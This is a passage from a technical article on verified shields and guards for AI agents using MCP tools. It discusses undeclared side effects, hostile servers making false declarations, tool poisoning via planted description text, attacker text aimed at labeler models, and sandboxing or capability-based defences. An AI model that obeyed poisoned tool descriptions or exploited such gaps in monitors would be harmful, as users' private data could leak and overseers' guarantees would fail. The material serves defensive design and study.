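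Shi and colleagues' checker flagged 9.93% of tools as inconsistent with their descriptions, and 24.8% of those mainly because of an undeclared side effect. Multiplying the two gives about 2.5% of all tools. The median server in Trofimov and Novikov's census offers 11 tools. If errors were independent, the probability that a set of 11 includes at least one tool with an undeclared side effect would be:

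> 1 − (1 − 0.025)¹¹ ≈ 24%

This figure isn't the probability of a violation, since some of these side effects don't matter to a given policy and the agent may never call the tool. It also leaves out the missing may-effects that the checker counted under other subtypes.

Assuming that errors are independent is a poor choice for tools from the same server, because the errors are concentrated in a small share of servers. If each server had the average of 8.7 tools and errors were independent, about 60% of servers would have at least one flagged tool. Shi and colleagues found that 35% did. Variation in server size explains some of the difference, but the clustering of errors probably explains much of it.

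Flagged tools on the same server also tend to have the same type of error. On servers with several flagged tools, 66% of those tools had the server's most common type of inconsistency. Shi and colleagues suggest that shared templates and documentation habits are one reason. A developer who adds analytics to one tool without mentioning it may well do the same for the others.

Clustering changes how faulty tools are distributed but not their expected number, which for a set of 11 is 11 × 0.025, or about 0.28. If the faulty tools came in groups of three, for example, the chance of getting any would fall to about 9%, but a builder who got one would get three. The 24% figure is more realistic for 11 tools from 11 unrelated servers than for all the tools of one server.

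### Errors that someone chooses

These rates all describe accidental errors, most of which don't affect a given policy. A hostile developer can make every declaration on a server true except the one a policy depends on. For the five-tool policy, a false declaration for `clear_session` would be enough to break the guarantee. The server can also behave as declared until a session contains valuable data. Even an accurately measured average error rate therefore doesn't limit the harm from a hostile server.

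The shield's game models the environment as an adversary that can choose only among the outcomes listed in a tool's declaration. If the declaration is complete and the server keeps to it, the shield protects the user even from a malicious developer, because it has planned for the worst listed outcome.

In a tool poisoning attack, someone places text in a tool's description to steer the language model towards calls that the user didn't intend. Poisoning alone doesn't defeat a sound shield, because the shield's proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its calls. It becomes dangerous when a declaration is also false, because the attacker can make the call that the shield misjudges much more likely, even if the agent would otherwise rarely make it.

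Hostile servers seem to be rare among published ones. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries. Among the servers from four of those registries, their scanner found 18 with suspicious tool descriptions. The scanner can't detect a false declaration that reads like an ordinary one, so this count doesn't measure how many servers make false declarations on purpose.

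A server can also become hostile after the builder has checked it. Li and Gao found weaknesses in registries that could let an attacker take over an existing server, and they point out that hosts with automatic updates accept changes to tool descriptions after installation. A host can detect a changed description by comparing it with the old one, but this won't catch a tool whose behaviour changes while its description stays the same.

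### HTTP's safe requests and the Google Web Accelerator

Relying on declarations of this kind has caused damage before. HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request web pages, labels each request with a method. A GET request asks for a page, and a POST request typically submits something, such as a form. Fielding's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol*, the standard in force in 2005, states that GET should do nothing beyond retrieval and "ought to be considered 'safe'". The GET label works much like `readOnlyHint`, except that it covers a whole class of requests on every website.

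On 4 May 2005, Google released a test version of its Web Accelerator, which fetched the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. Prefetching is harmless if GET requests only retrieve pages. But Basecamp and Backpack, two web applications from 37signals, used ordinary links for actions such as deleting.

Two days after the accelerator's release, Hicks (2005) reported in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* that a few users had complained about deleted accounts and that 37signals had traced the problem to the accelerator. The company's blog post *Google Web Accelerator* (Signal v. Noise, 2005) describes users' Backpack pages disappearing. The delete links had a confirmation step, but it ran in the browser, and the accelerator bypassed it.

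The accelerator gave no warning, so 37signals learned of the deletions from its users. As a precaution, Google had made the accelerator skip links with a question mark in the address, since links that delete something usually have one. Marissa Mayer, then a director at Google, told Hicks that this assumption might be wrong. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, conceded that deletions should technically use buttons instead of links, but argued that Google had to account for the many sites that don't follow the standard.

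In the comments on the blog post, the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson explained why the false label had gone unnoticed. Automated programs that follow links couldn't get past a login page, so many developers considered it acceptable to use GET links for actions on the pages behind it. The accelerator ran on the user's own computer, so it could reach those pages. A declaration can therefore be false for years without causing harm, until someone builds a program that relies on it, such as a shield that skips a check because a tool has `readOnlyHint` set to true.

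The accelerator also showed some users pages cached under other people's names, on as many as five sites. Mayer attributed this to how the sites had set the headers that the accelerator used to infer whether a page was meant for one person. Here too, the accelerator had relied on what each site declared.

In the standard, Fielding notes that nobody can ensure that a GET request has no side effects, and that users aren't accountable for effects they didn't request. The label "safe" therefore concerns responsibility more than behaviour. Fielding also warns that after a DELETE request, a client can't be certain the deletion has happened even if the server reports success, so a builder shouldn't treat the deletion as a must-effect.

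The current definition of a safe HTTP request also allows some side effects. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, describes safe requests as read-only but lets the server log them or keep statistics. Browsers still rely on the label when they fetch pages in advance. A weather service that recorded every query would fit this definition, but calling it while the session held private data would still break the five-tool policy.

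## Keeping a guarantee when declarations are uncertain

A builder can't check every claim about every tool, but a proof depends on only some of those claims. In the five-tool example, the guarantee holds even if the developer has set `idempotentHint` wrongly for `get_weather`, because the policy concerns private data and the abstraction doesn't count calls.

### Which declarations a proof uses

The builder can find which claims the proof uses by weakening them one at a time and solving the game again each time. If neither the verdicts nor the listed next states change, the proof doesn't use that claim. The builder has to compare both, because a false must-effect for `clear_session` leaves all 15 verdicts unchanged and makes only a next state wrong.

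The declarations of the five tools contain eleven negative claims, seven that a tool leaves a recorded fact unchanged and four that a call sends nothing outside. The proof uses all of them except the claim that `queue_digest` sends nothing at the moment of the call. It doesn't need that claim because the shield allows `queue_digest` only when the session contains no private data, so an immediate message would comply with the policy.

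The only positive claim that safety depends on is that `clear_session` removes the private data. If `read_notes` sometimes returned nothing, the shield would sometimes record a clean session as "private". Every call the shield allows in the "private" state is also safe in the "clean" state, so this mistake could only make the shield stricter. The same is true if `queue_digest` sometimes fails to queue anything.

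The list depends on the policy as well as the tools. If the weather service charged for each request and the policy limited spending, a wrong claim about idempotence could break the guarantee after a lost reply.

Some recent systems publish such a list. *Agenra* (2026), which checks an agent's calls with a verified core, states what the application must supply correctly. This includes the tools' effects, the classification of data sources, and the rules for issuing approvals. Tools must also perform only their declared effects. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) writes a similar requirement as a formula:

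> Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*)

Eff(*S*, *a*) is the set of protected effects that action *a* actually produces in state *S*, and Req(*a*) is the set the monitor verified before allowing the action. If a tool changes, a call to it can violate the formula even if the call looks the same as before.

Trofimov and Novikov recommend separating established properties from those that are assumed or unknown. A builder who marks each claim on the list this way can see where more checking would help. In the example, checks on `get_weather` should focus on whether it sends anything, brings in private data or queues a digest.

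### Combining sources

Several sources may describe the same tool and disagree. For a tool *t* with *n* sources, the safe rule is:

> May(*t*) = May₁(*t*) ∪ May₂(*t*) ∪ … ∪ Mayₙ(*t*)
>
> Must(*t*) = only the must-effects that the builder has established independently

The builder therefore includes every change that any source reports as possible. It treats a change as certain only with evidence beyond the developer's word, such as an analysis of every path through the code. If sources give different preconditions for a must-effect, the builder should require all of them.

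The first line is sound only if every real effect appears in at least one source. The weather tool, for example, secretly sends queries to an analytics company. Its description mentions only forecasts, its developer has marked it as closed-world, and a proxy between client and server records nothing unusual. The union of these three sources does not include sending, so the shield allows the call in "private" and the query leaves the system.

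Agreement between sources is weak evidence if they share an origin. The same developer usually writes the description and sets the hints, and a language model that writes a contract from the description will probably repeat its omissions. For each effect the proof has to exclude, the builder should therefore name a source that would have detected it. If no source covers an effect, such as what a remote service does with a request, the builder has to include it as a possible effect.

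An untrusted source may add effects to this list but never remove them, just as a shield must ignore permissive hints from an untrusted server. A server's additions should apply only to its own tools, because a hostile server could otherwise add effects to other servers' tools and get the shield to block them all.

*SchemaCaps* (2026), which deals with updates that widen what a tool's arguments can do, follows the same principle. It takes each argument's role from the client's own manifest, so a server can't make an argument look harmless by renaming it. If a call omits an argument that has no declared default, it treats the value as "server decides".

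*ChainCaps* (2026) applies a similar rule to data. Every value carries a budget, the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool combines values, the result may go only to destinations allowed by all of their budgets and by the tool's own policy. For example, if the agent may only display salary data, it may also only display a summary that combines that data with public news. This protection fails too if a malicious server hides an effect or declares too permissive a policy.

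*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) proves that under such rules, adding a tool to a chain can never relax the controls. It concludes that a reviewer needs to assess only the new tool's contribution. However, the proof compares declared controls, so it does not correct for anything missing from the new tool's declaration.

### What caution costs

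The loss from an extra may-effect depends on which tool it belongs to. The table shows the results of re-solving the five-tool game with one uncertain declaration at a time.

| What the builder can't rule out | Pairs allowed, of 15 | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | – |
| `get_weather` may send its arguments outside | 11 | Weather calls while notes are in the session |
| `read_notes` may send the notes outside | 10 | Reading notes at all |
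| `get_weather` may do anything | 9 | Weather calls at all |
| `clear_session` may fail, and the host can't check | 12 | Posting messages after the first note |

The doubt in the second row restricts the agent only a little. An agent that needs both the weather and the notes can ask for the forecast before reading the notes, or clear the session before it asks. If `get_weather` may do anything, the agent can't use it but can use the other four tools as before.

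The last row shows that the number of pairs is a poor measure of how much the shield restricts the agent. The shield still allows the same 12 pairs, but after `clear_session` it can't determine whether the session is "clean" or "private", so it may allow only calls that are safe in both. `post_message` isn't safe in "private", and no other tool removes the notes. After the first `read_notes`, the agent can therefore never again post a message or queue a digest. An assistant that answers mail from notes would be almost useless, even though the count is higher than in the three rows above.

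A builder with limited time should therefore start with tools that make other calls safe again. In the example, confirming one must-effect of `clear_session` is more useful than a complete review of `get_weather`.

Some gateways ask a person to decide doubtful cases. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), the gateway doesn't execute a call if it can't bound the call's effects, if the risk is too high, or if its confidence is too low. This is safe, but Yao and colleagues' figures on prompts suggest that users would have to answer many questions if calls to most tools were doubtful.

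### Observed outcomes in place of promised ones

A shield doesn't need a call's outcome declared in advance if it can check what happened before evaluating the next call. For example, the host can search the session after `clear_session`, as a live contract check would. MENTOR, Anand and colleagues' shield from October 2026, applies this idea to procedures such as booking travel or installing software.

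A language model first translates a company's manual into formal rules. A program then uses these rules to build a game that the agent plays against every possible outcome of a call. For instance, a booking can succeed or fail, and if the manual requires the agent to book a trip, that duty stays open until a booking succeeds. The shield blocks unsafe calls and marks those that bring the agent closer to fulfilling its open duties. When it blocks a call, it suggests either a marked call or a corrected version of the blocked one.

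The builder only has to declare that a booking can either succeed or fail, not which will happen. The shield then follows the outcome that occurs. Many tools reply in ordinary language, so a second language model, the labeler, reads each reply and assigns it at most one label from a short list. After a distance check, for example, the label records whether the route is at least 500 km long.

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as passed only if all five runs completed it while following the manual. The table gives the share of MANTRA benchmark tasks that two commercial models passed.

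| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| τ²-retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| τ²-airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors are between 5 and 8 percentage points, so the smallest gains could be chance. The remaining failures aren't all violations, because a run also fails if the agent stops without completing the task. After 25 calls on this benchmark, the shield also let the agent finish when it asked to, even if duties were still open. The results therefore measure how useful the shield is, not how often a rule about forbidden actions failed.

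The new assumption is that the labels are right, and in the Sneaky Sasquatch domain the results depended heavily on which model did the labeling. With GPT-4.1 as the labeler, Qwen3 as the agent passed 80% of tasks three runs in a row. It passed 70% with GPT-4.1 mini, 68% with a small model that Anand and colleagues had trained for the job, and between 2% and 7% with five other open models. Without any shield, Qwen3 passed 33% of these tasks even on the stricter test of five runs, so a shield that relied on any of those five models was worse than none. In τ²-retail, the choice of labeler made little difference.

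We can't tell from these failures how many wrong labels made the shield too strict and how many made it too permissive. Only the permissive errors matter for safety, and how often they occur depends partly on how the builder writes the rules. In the travel manual discussed earlier, the ban on short flights applies only after a reply labelled as below 500 km. Suppose the labeler assigns no label to a reply giving 400 km. The agent has made the required distance check and nothing triggers the ban, so the shield allows the flight. If the rule instead required a label of at least 500 km before any flight, the shield would block this one because the label is missing.

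A server that falsely reports success can mislead even a perfect labeler. An honest server may also return text that an attacker wrote, as *Agenra* notes of trusted retrieval tools, and the attacker could address that text to the labeler. Observation is therefore most reliable when the host inspects something it controls, such as its own conversation.

An agent may also make a wrong call and still get a correct-looking outcome. In the patient-intake tasks of SOP-Bench, another benchmark, Anand and colleagues found a simulated registration tool that ignores its arguments and always returns the right answer for the patient. The benchmark's scorer doesn't check the arguments either. In 68% of the unshielded Qwen3 runs scored as successful, the agent had registered a patient with details that didn't match its earlier lookups. MENTOR blocked such calls because it also checks arguments.

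If no reply arrives, there is nothing to label, and some guards then act cautiously. In *LEANGUARD*, the policy template for one benchmark blocks every new call while the outcome of an earlier one is unresolved. *Agenra* counts an approved attempt against the agent's quota even if nobody knows whether it succeeded. Blocking new calls could stop an agent permanently if the tool offers no way to find out the outcome. Counting the attempt lets the agent continue, but it only works for limits on how often something may happen.

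### Restricting what a tool can do

Observation comes too late for irreversible effects. For these, a builder can make a declaration true by removing the tool's ability to violate it.

Suppose `get_weather` runs on the user's machine with stored forecasts. The builder puts its server in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of files and network, and sets three limits:

1. The container has no network access, so a call can't send its arguments outside.
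2. The only files it can read are the forecasts, so a result can't bring the user's notes into the session.
3. The server has no access to the host's queue, so a call can't queue a digest.

These limits establish all three negative claims the proof uses about `get_weather`, whatever the code does. The builder should also stop the container from keeping files between runs. Otherwise the server could store the locations and send them if someone later gave the container network access.

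If the tool needs a live forecast, the builder can allow connections to the weather service alone, but must then change the claim from "sends nothing" to "sends only to this service". Under the five-tool policy, the shield would still have to block the call in "private", since the arguments leave the system.

Read-only credentials work in the same way. If `execute_sql` uses a database account that can't change anything, the builder can declare that no query deletes a row. The account must also lack permission to run stored functions that write or send data. Read access may still bring private data into the session, so this may-effect stays in the model.

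Restriction can't establish must-effects. For example, no limit on `clear_session` can force it to remove the notes. Restriction supports claims about what a tool leaves alone, and it can be combined with observation, which supports claims about what the tool achieves.

*AgentBound* (2025) presents a system that runs existing MCP servers in containers without changing their code. A server starts with no privileges and gets only those that its manifest lists and the user approves. The container limits which folders, network addresses, and secrets the server can access. If a developer leaves a network connection out of the manifest, the connection fails and the tool may stop working, which someone will probably notice, whereas the same omission from a description that a shield relies on may make the shield unsafe. A manifest that lists more privileges than the server needs is still a problem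 if the user approves it without reading it.

In *L3M* (2026), a system for agents that extend themselves, tools can act only through tokens. A file token specifies the folders a tool may write to, a network token the hosts it may reach, and a Git token the branches and remote repositories it may use. The language model receives only the tools whose effects its tokens cover. The system won't start if a tool's actions are labeled as easier to undo than its declared effects allow. The token system is stricter than a container around a whole server, but developers have to write their tools for it.

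A monitor that controls effects as they happen doesn't need to know them in advance. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that no procedure can decide beforehand, for every program, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden effect. The proof uses a tool that simulates another program and causes the forbidden effect if and only if that program halts. A procedure that could decide the question for all such tools would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Analysis can still decide it for many individual tools, but for others it will have to return "unknown".

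The monitor avoids this problem only if every effect passes through it. It also can't replace the shield, since blocking an effect partway through a call may leave a task half finished, and the monitor may allow an effect that causes trouble later.

A declaration that a server is isolated can also be false. Huang and colleagues point out that local MCP servers typically run with the user's own file permissions, and that running a server as a separate process doesn't limit its access to files without an explicit policy. A builder who records such a server as "isolated" has made a false declaration about every tool on it. Similarly, a list of allowed network addresses may include a service that forwards data to anyone.

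Still, a builder can check one container configuration more easily than the code of every tool inside it. The builder can run a test program in the container that tries to read a forbidden file or open a connection. This program attempts the forbidden action directly, whereas a test of the tool itself finds a hidden effect only if some call triggers it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends a similar set-up for all servers, with read-only file systems by default and write access only to named folders.

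None of this works for a server on someone else's machine, and about half the servers in Trofimov and Novikov's registry snapshot can run that way. The host can control what it sends to such a server, but not what happens afterwards.

Simple controls can nevertheless cover a large share of written policies. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, analysed the requirements in three benchmarks for specialised agents, such as airline and medical assistants. They judged 74% of the requirements enforceable by fixed rules, and 95% of those needed only simple checks, mostly on a call's arguments. When the requirements appeared only in the prompt, agents violated enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. The checks eliminated these violations without lowering the completion rate. However, these three benchmarks have precise rules, and 85% of the 80 security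 and safety benchmarks in the same study have no verifiable ones. The enforceable share may therefore be lower than 74% for agents with open-ended tasks.

### Shields for uncertain models

If a tool's outcomes are random, the builder can use a robust shield, which works with ranges of probabilities instead of single values. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate these ranges from samples of each action in each state. More samples narrow the ranges, so the shield can allow more actions.

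In simulated tests, including versions of the game Pac-Man, these shields kept the risk of a violation below the chosen threshold. Shields that treated the estimates as exact often exceeded it when there were few samples. Caution lowered performance when data was limited, and in one environment the ranges were at first too wide for any shield to meet the threshold.

Sampling alone can't prove that an outcome is impossible, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues stress. One solution is to assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. Suppose `clear_session` removes the private data in all *N* test calls, and the builder assumes that no possible outcome is rarer than 1%. With their method and an error budget of 5% for this one estimate, the builder can exclude failure when:

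> (0.05 / 2)^(1/*N*) > 1 − 0.01, so *N* ≥ 368

If the minimum is one in a million, the builder needs about 3.7 million calls. So the minimum is another declaration, and it is hard to justify for tools because a failure that an attacker can trigger with a particular argument has no fixed probability.

### When an undeclared effect comes to light

A tool may do something during a run that its declaration omits, and a network log or a failed check may show this. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that can respond. When a checker finds an event that contradicts the model's assumptions, the system pauses the agent, weakens the assumptions until they allow the event, and computes a new shield.

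The adaptive shield was tested on a simulated mine, where a pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane. The original model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no shield can satisfy both rules, so the adaptive shield changed the first rule to require pumping only when there is no methane. In tests where both occurred, a fixed shield that enforced the original rules failed every time, while the adaptive shield succeeded every time, with success defined by the changed rules.

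In a second test, a submarine game, oxygen ran out faster than the model assumed. The repair kept the rule that the submarine must never run out of oxygen and gave up only some of the goals for reaching divers. A shield over tools should use the same order of priority. Software shouldn't relax a rule about private data so that a run can continue, even if the agent has to abandon its task.

For a fixed rule, the response has five steps:

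1. The host blocks all new calls.
2. The builder or a program adds the newly found effect to the tool's declaration, and to those of similar tools on the same server if they may share it.
3. The shield goes through the record of the run again with the new declaration and lists every state the session could now be in.
4. It solves the game again.
5. The agent continues only if every listed state is in the new winning region. Otherwise the host has to find out which state is real or stop the run.

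The third step is easy to forget. Suppose the agent has called `get_weather` and then `read_notes`, and the host learns that `get_weather` sometimes queues a digest. The shield has recorded the session's state as "private", but it could also be "both", a state in which the system may send the notes at any moment. Correcting only future entries would leave this danger in place.

The host therefore has to check the queue. If the queue is empty, the agent can continue in "private", and the new shield allows 11 of the 15 pairs, because it now blocks `get_weather` while notes are in the session. If a digest is waiting, no call by the agent is certain to prevent the violation. Stopping the agent wouldn't help either, so the host has to cancel the digest before the system sends it.
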